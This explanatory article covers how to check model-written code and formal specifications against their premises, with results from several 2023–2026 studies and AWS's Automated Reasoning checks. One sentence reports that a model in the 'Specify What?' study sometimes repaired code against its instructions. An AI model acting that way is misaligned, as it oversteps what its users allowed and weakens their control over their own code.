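# Verifying Model-Generated Code and Formal Specifications Against Stated Premises

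## What it means for code to follow from stated premises

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The proofs used to take far more work than the programs, so engineers reserved the method for software in which a mistake has serious consequences, such as flight controls, compilers and operating-system kernels. Large language models, which power coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, now write programs and, increasingly, the formal specifications and proofs as well. Anyone who receives all three from a model needs to know what the proof depends on.

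A premise is anything a verification result depends on. Some premises are requirements, which state what the code must do, usually first in ordinary language, as in "return the average of the list". Others are assumptions, which the proof relies on but does not establish, such as that the list is not empty or that the machine adds correctly. A specification is the requirements and the input assumptions written in a formal language that a machine can check.

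Proofs are useful in addition to tests because a proof covers every input, relative to its premises. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how likely tests are to miss a bug. If a bug affects a fraction ε of all inputs, and a tester draws k inputs independently at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)^k. A thousand tests therefore miss a bug that affects one input in 10,000 with probability about 0.905. Real test suites are not random samples, and a good tester aims at the awkward cases, but no finite suite can cover an infinite range of inputs.

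### Entailment and provability

Premises entail a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. A single counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false, is enough to show that they don't entail it. For example, "n is prime" and "n is greater than 2" entail "n is odd". Without "n is greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample. For programs, a situation is a possible run, which consists of a particular input and anything else the result may depend on.

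A claim is provable from some premises if there is a finite derivation that starts from them and uses only permitted rules. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000, revised June 2026), Γ ⊨ φ means that the premises Γ entail φ, while Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is derivable from Γ. A machine can check a derivation line by line because it is a finite text, whereas entailment concerns truth across all situations, which are usually too numerous to inspect one by one because there are infinitely many.

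A proof system is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, so that Γ ⊨ φ whenever Γ ⊢ φ. Logicians prove soundness by induction on the length of the derivation. The induction works because each rule preserves truth, so no sequence of steps can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If a prover is sound, an accepted proof shows that no counterexample exists, not just that the steps follow the prover's rules.

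The converse property, completeness, holds for classical first-order logic, but it helps little when a prover runs out of time. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write code for the 189 tasks of Verina, a benchmark for the Lean proof system. The same model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each test-passing program correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it incorrect. For 113 of the 189 programs, about 60%, the code passed every test but neither proof succeeded. A stronger prover or more attempts would presumably reduce that share. A failed proof attempt therefore doesn't show that the code is incorrect; only a counterexample does.

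Contradictory premises entail every claim. A counterexample would be a situation where the premises are all true and the claim is false, but contradictory premises can never all be true together. The claim can also be derived. If the premises yield both A and not-A, they still yield both when we assume not-B, for any sentence B. That assumption therefore leads to a contradiction, so B follows. Some logicians reject this inference because B may have nothing to do with the premises, and they have developed "paraconsistent" logics without it. Mainstream verification tools allow it, so they will certify any program given the premise that an input is both positive and negative. Engineers call the result a vacuous proof, and detecting one requires a separate check that the premises can all be true together.

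### The Hoare triple

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare introduced a notation for claims about programs that is still standard, though the braces have moved. A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q is true afterwards. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} means that if x is at least zero and the program adds one to it, x is at least one afterwards. P is called the precondition and Q the postcondition. For a single function, the two together form its contract.

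A Hoare triple is a claim only about runs in which the program C finishes. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds one to q as long as y is no greater than r. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that on completion r is less than y and x = r + y × q. If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, but the triple is still true because the program never finishes. Hoare noted that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. Proving termination takes a further argument, typically that some quantity decreases on every pass of the loop and cannot decrease forever.

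For a function that does nothing except turn an input x into an output y, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the contract as one formula:

for all x and y: if P(x) and y = C(x), then Q(x, y).

In this form, the triple is an entailment with premises P(x) and y = C(x) and conclusion Q(x, y). A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Verification tools break the formula into smaller ones, called proof obligations, and try to prove each one.

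### What the code must meet and what the proof may use

P is the assumption and Q is the requirement, though they look alike in the notation. A prover checks the code against Q and may use P at any step without proving it. The proof is valid whether or not P is ever true in practice.

A function can assume its precondition P, but any code that calls the function must first show that P holds. Hoare saw that this helps with large programs, because the proof of a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of every program that uses it. At the outermost function, though, the caller is a user, a sensor or a network, whose behavior no proof covers.

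Many assumptions never appear in a contract. Hoare listed nine axioms of arithmetic and observed that, for non-negative integers, they hold under three treatments of overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the machine to represent. The program may stop, the largest representable number may replace the result, or the count may wrap round to zero. A proof that uses only the nine axioms holds on all three kinds of machine, but one that also assumes "there is no largest number" holds on none of them. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of Java's standard binary search, which computed the midpoint of a range as (lo + hi) / 2. This is correct for mathematical integers but overflows on very large arrays, and the bug survived for nearly a decade.

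Hoare's rule of consequence explains much of what goes wrong with premises. If {P} C {Q} holds, it still holds after somebody replaces P with a stronger condition that implies it, or Q with a weaker condition that follows from it. Either change makes the triple easier to prove but less useful. A person or model stuck on a proof can therefore always obtain one by assuming more or requiring less. At the extremes, every program is provable if the precondition is never true or the postcondition is always true.

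### A sorting program that does not sort

Suppose the only requirement on a sorting program is "the output is in ascending order". Princeton University's *Sort*, a 2020 textbook chapter for the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq), defines a sorted list with three clauses. The empty list is sorted, and so is a list with one element. A list that begins with x and then y is sorted if x ≤ y and the part from y onwards is sorted.

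A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list has output in ascending order for every input, by the clause for empty lists. The proof takes one step, and any sound checker will accept it. Lecture notes from Northeastern University in 2009 give a similar program that returns only the first element of its input. It also passes, by the clause for one-element lists.

The missing requirement is that the output has the same elements as the input, each occurring the same number of times. The usual formal term for this is permutation. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on Lean, gives the full specification as a sentence to read aloud: for every list xs, sort xs is sorted and sort xs is a permutation of xs.

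A sorting specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to be a permutation of the input. For the input [3, 1, 3], the permutation requirement excludes the empty list and [3], which are in ascending order but are missing elements. It also excludes [1, 3], which a program that sorts and drops repeats would return, because one of the 3s is missing. That output would pass if the specification required only that the same numbers occur in both lists. The ordering requirement excludes [3, 1, 3], which a program that returns its input unchanged would produce. Only [1, 3, 3] meets both requirements. For plain numbers, every input has exactly one output that meets both, so the specification excludes every incorrect program.

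*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two arrays. It required that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it did not require every common element to appear in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. Changing one "if" to "if and only if" fixed the specification.

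### Four defects in the premises

A premise can be too strong, too weak, missing or wrong, and the consequences depend on whether it is an assumption or a requirement.

| Defect | What happens | With a sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption too strong | The proof succeeds, but the guarantee does not cover real executions | Assume that the input is already in ascending order: a program that returns its input unchanged passes |
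| Assumption missing | The proof fails, even if the code works on every input it will ever receive | A program that tallies the values 0 to 99 needs the assumption that no other value occurs |
| Requirement too weak | Wrong programs pass | Require only ascending order: a program that returns the empty list passes |
| Requirement wrong | Correct programs fail, or the proof certifies the wrong behaviour | Require each element to exceed the one before: a correct sort fails on [2, 2]. Require descending order: a backwards sort passes |

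Language models produce these defects in practice, sometimes two in one contract. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a contract that a model wrote for `changeCase`, a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the contract without errors. Yet the precondition excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be a capital letter between A and Z, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it.

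*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a study of specifications that models wrote for the Rust verifier Verus, includes some that are too permissive and others that are too strict. One task required the two numbers in each pair to have no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that forbids only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepts (3, 6). On another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the permitted outputs with a complicated union of intervals that excluded correct solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 specified the same task correctly with a simpler condition on each column. Some preconditions in the study also left out the property that a correctness proof would depend on.

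An omission like that tends to be discovered when the proof gets stuck, but it may go unnoticed if the code doesn't rely on the missing assumption. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports a task whose description required a non-empty array. The generated contract omitted this condition, but the code handled empty arrays anyway.

Checking the postcondition, however closely, does not reveal an assumption that is too strong. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification by hand whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the test set and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition excluded every input the function was supposed to handle. They use it to show that this failure is possible, and it does not measure how often models commit it.

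In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. They then inspected a random sample of the successes by hand, five for each combination of language and data source. Of the specifications in this sample, roughly 9% were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of their originals. The sample was small and came from benchmark problems, not production software.

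A wrong requirement is hardest to notice when the code shares the error. Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this may mean [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. If a model writes both the specification and the code for the reading the user did not intend, the proof will succeed.

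### From requirement to proof

Four items stand in a chain, and the dashed arrow marks the link that no machine can prove:

requirement ⇢ specification → code → proof

A machine can prove that code meets its specification and check the proof, but it cannot prove that the specification captures the requirement. A proof relates formal statements to each other, and the requirement is a sentence in English or an idea in somebody's head. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

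People can still gather evidence about that link. The Princeton chapter gives a second definition of "sorted", based on positions, in which the element at i is no greater than the element at j whenever i comes before j. The reader then has to prove the two definitions equivalent, and a machine can check the proof because both are formal. If the definitions agree, a slip in either one is less likely, though two definitions by the same author can share a misunderstanding. Test cases also help. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a weak, an overly strong and a correct postcondition for the same function on different attempts. The verifier accepted the function body against all three, and only the tests exposed the weak and overly strong ones.

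### Three families of tools

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic formulas and decides whether they can all be true at once. To check whether premises entail a claim, a verifier gives the solver the premises and the negation of the claim. The entailment holds if these formulas cannot all be true; otherwise, the solution is a counterexample.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a model writes a proof step by step, and a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof.

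A model checker takes a model of a system, often a design with several processes running at once, and searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it reports the steps that lead to that state. If it examines every reachable state without finding one, the property holds for the model.

The choice of tool affects how often models find a proof. Bursuc and colleagues found in 2025 that 82% of the tasks in Dafny were solved by at least one of the models they tested, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus, unlike Lean, rely on SMT solvers. The researchers attributed Lean's lower rate partly to training data, which for Lean contained mostly mathematical theorems and little program verification. They attributed Verus's lower rate relative to Dafny partly to machine-level details, such as overflow, that Dafny's mathematical integers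 leave out.

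## Writing a formal specification from a natural-language requirement

A faithful specification allows exactly the behaviour the requirement allows, so it is neither too weak nor too strict. Researchers call these two properties "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, whereas *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls it sound if it allows no incorrect behaviour.

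### Text, code or both

A model can write a specification from the text of the requirement, from code that is supposed to meet it, or from both. The text states what the user wants, and the code supplies details a verifier needs, such as variable names, array bounds and the structure of loops. To verify a loop, most tools need a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Loop invariants are hard to write without seeing the loop.

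In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models to turn a function's description into a postcondition, written as a Python or Java assertion that the program checks as it runs. Their default prompt contained only the description, and a variant added reference code. The postconditions caught 64 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri, a co-author, puts that at one bug in eight, including some that an older tool, Daikon, had missed. Daikon infers conditions from recorded runs of a program, so those conditions describe only what the program did. One of the 64 bugs made a function lose precision when reversing the direction of a line. GPT-4's postcondition caught it by requiring the new direction to be the exact negation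 of the old one.

The same study shows why a model may do better by specifying less. One task was to replace spaces with underscores, and runs of more than two spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4 wrote a complicated, incorrect postcondition when Endres and colleagues asked it to cover the whole task. When they asked for a single aspect, it wrote a correct one, which required only that the output contain no spaces. This postcondition is weak, since any text without spaces satisfies it.

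Tools that start from the code usually assume that the code is correct and measure quality by whether the proof succeeds. *Path2Spec* (2026) compares contracts from one such tool, SpecGen, running on GPT-3.5-turbo, with contracts that people wrote. The main fault was oversimplification, in which the model merged the conditions for separate branches of the code into one loose condition. For a function that returns the absolute value of x, for example, the merged condition might be "the result is at least 0", which a function that always returns 0 also meets. The proof still succeeds with the loose condition, so proof success does not reveal the fault.

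Models don't always base a specification on what the code does, because names in the code can hint at the requirement. *Specify What?* (2024) tested a model on eight C programs with bugs. When the model could infer the purpose from a function's name or the surrounding code, it tended to write a contract for that purpose, even where the code contradicted it. Occasionally it repaired the code, against instructions.

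A specification should also not depend on a particular program. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts only the elements at positions divisible by three. Translating a Python solution into Rocq would tie the specification to one algorithm. The paper's specification instead requires that the output be a permutation of the input, that the elements at positions divisible by three be in ascending order, and that all other positions keep their elements.

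Yang and colleagues had six models write specifications for 164 tasks, giving them a description and a reference program for each. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepts every correct test case and could not prove that it accepts any wrong one. The wrong cases came from deliberately altered programs. Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The difficulty of the proofs accounts for much of the failure. Even with expert-written specifications, the best model proved all the correct cases for only 50 of the 164 tasks (30%).

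### Why contracts that copy the code are easy to prove

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, compared these inputs on the same programs and then tested what happens when the code is wrong. Their benchmark has 1,403 short C programs, all based on human solutions to 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 500 are correct and 903 give wrong answers. The models wrote contracts in ACSL, a language for annotating C programs. The verifier Frama-C turned each contract and program into proof obligations and passed them to SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds.

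The three models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro. The researchers switched off thinking mode to get concise answers, so the results may understate what the models can do when they reason at length.

Each kind of input produced 1,500 contracts for the 500 correct programs. "Signature" here means the function's name and the types of its inputs and output, without its body.

| Input to the model | Contracts verified | Programs without loops | Programs with loops |
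|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 341 (22.7%) | 61% | 12% |
| Requirement and code | 277 (18.5%) | 57% | 8% |
| Requirement and signature | 139 (9.3%) | 42% | 0.4% |

The low rate for the signature fits the need for loop invariants, since only five contracts for programs with loops verified without the function body. Adding the requirement to the code lowered the rate, which is more surprising. Nearly all of that drop came from GPT-5.5, whose verified contracts fell from 183 to 126. The other two models lost one and six.

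Wang and colleagues use a cell-counting problem to explain the drop. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and a rhombus of order n consists of the rhombus of order n − 1 and every cell that shares a side with it. The counts for orders 1 to 4 are 1, 5, 13 and 25. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1.

From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1". This is the expression the program returns, so the proof is immediate. With the requirement as well, the model defined the count recursively, as the requirement does:

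rc(1) = 1, and rc(n) = rc(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2.

The postcondition was then "the result equals rc(n)". To verify it, Frama-C had to prove that the recursive definition and the program's formula always agree. On paper this takes one line of induction. If the formula holds for n − 1, then rc(n) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1), which simplifies to 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C and its solvers don't carry out such an induction automatically, so verification failed even though the program and the contract were both correct.

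The contract that failed is the more informative of the two. Suppose the program mistakenly returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 5 cells for a rhombus of order 1. A contract copied from the code would contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed. The recursive contract would expose the mistake, because rc(1) is 1. But the recursive contract also rests on an unchecked step. The requirement doesn't say that each step adds 4(n − 1) cells, so the model had to work that out.

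The preconditions differ in the same way. The contract from the code allows n from 0 to 32,768, the largest n for which the result fits in a 32-bit integer. This range reflects what the machine can compute, and it includes n = 0, for which the requirement defines no rhombus. The contract from the requirement and the code allows n from 1 to 100, presumably the range in the contest problem.

### When the code is wrong

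Wang and colleagues next gave each model the requirement and an incorrect program, without revealing that the program was incorrect. A faithful contract must fail verification here, because the program does not do what the contract requires. A contract that passes may be weak, or it may be misled, meaning it copies the faulty code's behaviour instead of stating the requirement.

Three models and 903 programs gave 2,709 attempts:

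| Result | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not valid ACSL | 979 | 36% |
| Faithful; verification fails | 676 | 25% |
| Wrong in some other way; verification fails | 368 | 14% |
| Misled; verification succeeds | 111 | 4% |
| Weak; verification succeeds | 74 | 3% |
| Unclassified | 501 | 18% |

Given both the requirement and the code, the models produced 462 contracts that verified, 277 for correct programs and 185 for incorrect ones. Programs of either kind seldom passed. Two in five successful proofs were for programs that give wrong answers. The benchmark contains nearly twice as many incorrect programs as correct ones, but even with equal numbers the share would be about 27%, which is far too high to treat a successful proof as a sign that the program meets its requirement.

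Most false passes came from simple programs. On incorrect programs without loops, 22% of attempts ended in a successful proof, compared with 3% on incorrect programs with loops. The models rarely wrote anything Frama-C could prove for programs with loops, so better handling of loops could lead to more false passes unless the contracts also become more faithful.

A failed proof is also weak evidence. Of the 1,545 valid contracts that failed verification, fewer than half counted as faithful. Others failed because they were wrong, too complicated to classify or too hard to prove.

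These labels are approximate. To assign them, the researchers turned each contract into run-time checks and ran the program on up to 40 tests. A contract that failed verification counted as faithful if it accepted fewer than 60% of the runs with wrong answers. This lenient rule did not check whether the contract also rejected right answers. The labels may also miss faithful contracts among the 501 left unclassified. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 of these, often with extra definitions that the run-time checker could not handle, so its true rate is especially uncertain. On 150 contracts that the researchers also labelled by hand, the manual and automatic labels agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

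The rule that separates misled from weak contracts is harder to defend. It counts a verified contract as misled if the run-time checks reject more than a set share of the program's runs. But a program that provably meets its contract should break it at run time only in special cases, such as when a test input violates the precondition. A contract that copied the faulty code exactly would reject no runs, so the rule would count it as weak. The hand labels, with 48 misled contracts and 27 weak ones, still give some independent support to the finding that misled contracts are more common.

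### What repeated repair does

Many tools improve a generated contract by sending the verifier's error message back to the model and trying again until the proof succeeds. If the code is incorrect, the proof can succeed only with a contract that doesn't faithfully express the requirement.

Wang and colleagues built a workflow called RULER to avoid this. The model first derives preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It is then given the code and writes the full contract, which Frama-C checks. A second model decides whether to continue, and it can stop the process even if verification has failed, provided it rates the contract as faithful.

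Without repair, separating the two stages reduced the number of verified contracts for correct programs from 277 to 248 and barely changed the number of faithful contracts for incorrect programs, which went from 676 to 680. With up to three rounds of repair, these numbers rose to 364 and 799, increasing the share of incorrect programs with a faithful contract from 25% to 29%.

GPT-5.5 was the exception, because repair helped it on correct programs but reduced its number of faithful contracts on incorrect ones from 256 to 251. Its rate peaked after one round of repair and then declined. The researchers infer that models cannot reliably tell when a contract already captures the requirement, and that further changes may bring it closer to the faulty code. A drop of five contracts is small, but more repair also did not consistently reduce the numbers of wrong, misled and weak contracts across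 the three models.

### A comparison with reasoning in plain English

To judge only whether a program meets its requirement, a model can reason about the code without a formal specification. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hoare triples by writing the conditions in English, as in `{x is a full name} x = x.split()[0] {x is a first name}`. A model extracts the precondition from the requirement, then works through the program and describes the possible states after each block. It then reads the program with these descriptions inserted and judges whether it meets the requirement.

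The descriptions help because they make the model work out what each block actually does. In one test program, a wrongly indented line updated the best result once, after the loop, instead of on every pass. Qwen2.5-72B detected the bug in 35% of its answers without the descriptions and 85% with them. The verdict still comes from a model, however, so it carries no formal guarantee.

Wang and colleagues compared HoarePrompt with their contracts on 557 programs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect programs rejected. Random guessing scores 0.5. HoarePrompt averaged 0.79 across the three models, while the best contract-based method averaged 0.27.

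The scoring method seems to be part of the reason the score is so far below chance. The published error rates match a rule that counts an incorrect program as an error whenever its contract was not faithful, even if verification failed and so rejected the program. If the score depends only on whether the proof succeeded, contracts written from the requirement and the code have a balanced accuracy of about 0.56, calculated from the counts for the full benchmark.

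HoarePrompt is still well ahead on that measure. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones. Contracts from the same model verified for 25% of correct programs and 4% of incorrect ones across the full benchmark. HoarePrompt used several times as many tokens as a single request for a contract. Bouras and colleagues found that having HoarePrompt describe the first few passes of a loop before summarising it improved the verdicts, but in the later comparison this lowered accuracy for all three models.

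### Splitting the requirement and tracing the tests

One way to keep faulty code from shaping the specification is to derive it from the text and check it against tests. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, describe a system called VeriSpecGen that does this in Lean. It proceeds as follows:

1. A model splits the description into atomic requirements, each a single property that an example can confirm or refute. For "find the most frequent element", these are that the list is not empty, that the result occurs at least as often as any other element, and that a stated rule settles ties.
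2. For each atomic requirement, a model writes tests of three kinds: valid inputs with correct outputs, valid inputs with wrong outputs, and inputs that the precondition should exclude. The system records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. A model writes the specification, with separate clauses for separate requirements.
4. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification gives the right result on each test. If it can do neither, a language model judges that test.
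5. When a test fails, the system looks up its requirement and asks the model to repair the matching clause. In the list [1, 2], both numbers occur once, and the rule for ties makes 2 a wrong answer. If a draft accepts 2, the failure leads to the clause about ties, and the model can leave the others alone.
6. Once every test passes, a model looks for new tests that break the specification. Any that succeed start another round of repair.

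On the Verina benchmark, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score for writing specifications from 59.0% to 86.6%. The score was based on Verina's own tests, which the system never saw.

Recording which test belongs to which requirement matters most for weaker models. Ye and colleagues also tried a version that kept the tests but didn't split the requirements into atomic ones or link failures to clauses. With this version, Opus 4.5 still improved, to 73.8%, but Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model, fell from 29.3% to 20.9%. The full method raised the smaller model's score to 50.3%. Similarly, training a four-billion-parameter model on records of the splitting and repair steps raised its score from 14.7% to 30.3%, while training it only on finished specifications lowered its score to 9.5%.

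VeriSpecGen's weak point is where its tests get their expected outputs. In these experiments, a model wrote a program for each task, and the system ran it to get those outputs. The system never copies the program's logic into the specification. But if the program is based on a misreading of the requirement, the tests will be too, and repair will then push the specification towards that misreading.

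### Asking the user to confirm

Only the user can settle what an ambiguous requirement means, but few users can read Lean or ACSL. One option is back-translation, in which a model turns the specification back into English for comparison with the original requirement. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal language that the user can read directly. Its system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers.

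Their motivating example is the request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". In Ansible this could mean copying within the remote machine, from the controlling machine to the remote one, or in the opposite direction. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six models they tried wrote only programs that copy from the controlling machine. A formal query removes the ambiguity because it names the machine for each path, as in this query for a similar task:

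move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"

In the intended process, a model translates the user's request into a query, and the user confirms or corrects it. A model then writes the program, and a verifier works out the program's effects for every possible starting state and compares them with the query. The query language leaves out technical details that the user might get wrong. For example, a query can use the name "numpy", and a database supplies the package name for each operating system. The verifier also lists anything the program assumes or does beyond the query, such as relying on a user account that may not exist, so that the user can object.

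Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 1,260 programs that six models wrote for 21 tasks. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Many of the correct programs it rejected used an equally valid alternative that the database did not list, such as a different path to the same shell.

Of the 70 incorrect programs that the verifier accepted, 49 came from the task of copying a file, even though its query named the right machine. A program that copied from the controlling machine would give the right result if the file there happened to have the right contents, so the verifier accepted the program on that assumption and listed the assumption in its output. A user could easily have rejected it, but the experiment left out the user's final check and accepted every program that satisfied the query. The researchers also wrote all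 the queries by hand. The experiment therefore tests only the verifier, and doesn't show whether models can write good queries or whether users would notice bad ones.

A user can also confirm examples instead of formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of generated programs that participants judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Users can also reuse the tests they approve to check later versions of the code.

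Lahiri groups such methods under the name "intent formalization", the translation of informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. These specifications range from a few approved tests, through assertions and full logical contracts, to specialised languages from which a tool generates the code. 3DGen, a system of the last kind, uses models to translate the written standards for network protocols into a language for data formats. A verified compiler then produces the code that reads the data. The system has covered 20 formats.

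Nearly all of this evidence comes from small, self-contained tasks with a written description. Most programming work modifies existing software, and the request may be only "fix this bug" or "add caching". Lahiri lists such changes among the open problems because the specification must capture the new behaviour and all existing behaviour that should stay the same, much of which nobody has written down.

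## Checking entailment with a solver or a language model

Once a set of rules and a claim are both in a formal language, an SMT solver can usually decide whether the claim follows from the rules. Formulas are "satisfiable" if some values make them all true at once, and the solver shows that they are by giving such values.

Write Γ for the rules together with the known facts of a case, and c for the claim. The method needs at most three questions:

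1. Is Γ satisfiable on its own? If not, report that the premises contradict each other, and stop.
2. Is Γ satisfiable together with "not c"? If not, c follows from Γ.
3. Is Γ satisfiable together with c? If not, Γ refutes c.

If the answer is yes all three times, Γ leaves c undetermined.

Question 1 has to come first because contradictory premises entail both c and "not c". It is also the separate check that detects vacuous proofs of code.

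"Undetermined" is a definite result because the solver has found one situation in which Γ and c are both true and another in which Γ is true and c is false. Comparing the two shows what information is missing. If the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown", the result gives no information about c.

### The parental-leave rule

Automated Reasoning checks is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the following rule as an example. It is in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before the things it applies to:

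`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Stated in English, the rule is that a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. Suppose a chatbot tells three full-time employees that they are eligible.

| Known facts | Can "not eligible" be true? | Can "eligible" be true? | Result for "eligible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | No | Yes | Follows |
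| Full-time, tenure unstated | Yes, if tenure is 12 months or less | Yes | Undetermined |
| Full-time, 6 months | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

The last claim is not refuted, though most people would expect it to be. An if-then formula is true whenever its condition is false, so the rule doesn't determine whether someone with six months' tenure is eligible. It gives one way to become eligible and doesn't exclude others. Refuting the claim also requires the converse rule, that an employee is eligible only if full-time and employed for more than 12 months. With that rule added, being eligible contradicts having only six months' tenure.

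Whether to add the converse depends on what the company meant. If another clause grants leave to staff who transfer from a subsidiary, an "only if" rule would contradict that clause for everyone who transferred recently. A test that expects leave to be refused at six months would at least expose the gap. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that finds rule changes that would make a customer's tests pass, though the resulting rules can only be as good as the tests.

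Suppose the policy contains `eligibleForParentalLeave` with no condition. AWS calls this a bare assertion, and it makes everyone eligible. If an employee writes "I'm not eligible for parental leave, so what else can I take?", the stated fact conflicts with the assertion, and the method stops at question 1 with contradictory premises. If the employee only asks whether they are eligible, and the chatbot answers "you are not eligible", ineligibility is the claim instead of a premise, and the result is a refutation. The assertion does more damage when it causes no conflict, because the claim that a part-time employee in their first week is eligible then follows from the policy without a warning.

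### Amazon's result types

Automated Reasoning checks has seven result types. Four of them correspond to the outcomes above, and AWS recommends a different response to each.

| Outcome | Amazon's result | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Premises contradict each other | IMPOSSIBLE | Look for a contradiction in the input, then in the policy |
| Claim follows | VALID | Send the answer to the user |
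| Claim refuted | INVALID | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Claim undetermined | SATISFIABLE | Add the missing condition, or ask the user about it |

The other three results mean that the solver has nothing to decide or cannot decide it. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means that the text has competing logical readings. NO_TRANSLATIONS means that the policy has no variables for some or all of the text. TOO_COMPLEX means that the input exceeds the service's capacity, which can happen when it contains exponents or irrational numbers.

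A solver cannot process the employee's question in plain English, so language models first translate the question and answer into premises and claims. To guard against bad translations, the service has three models translate the same text independently, as An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. For each pair of premises P and claim C, the solver counts the translations that entail "if P then C" without contradicting P. The second condition is needed because a translation that contradicts P entails the formula trivially. By default, all three must agree; otherwise the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.

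Translations can agree with each other and still leave out part of the original text. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may return VALID. It lists the untranslated words with the result, but someone has to read them to notice the omission.

Rules can also contradict each other only in certain cases. An and colleagues formalised an airline's refund policy, and their first version contained two individually reasonable rules. A passenger who does not travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, and a passenger who is denied boarding gets one. The rules are satisfiable together, but they conflict for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, so the service returned IMPOSSIBLE. The original document listed denied boarding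 as an exception in a later section, but the translation did not connect it with the general rule.

Their main example shows how the solver helps when the arithmetic is complicated. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which are sold in batches of five. Each credit costs $0.60 and covers $1 of admission. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough.

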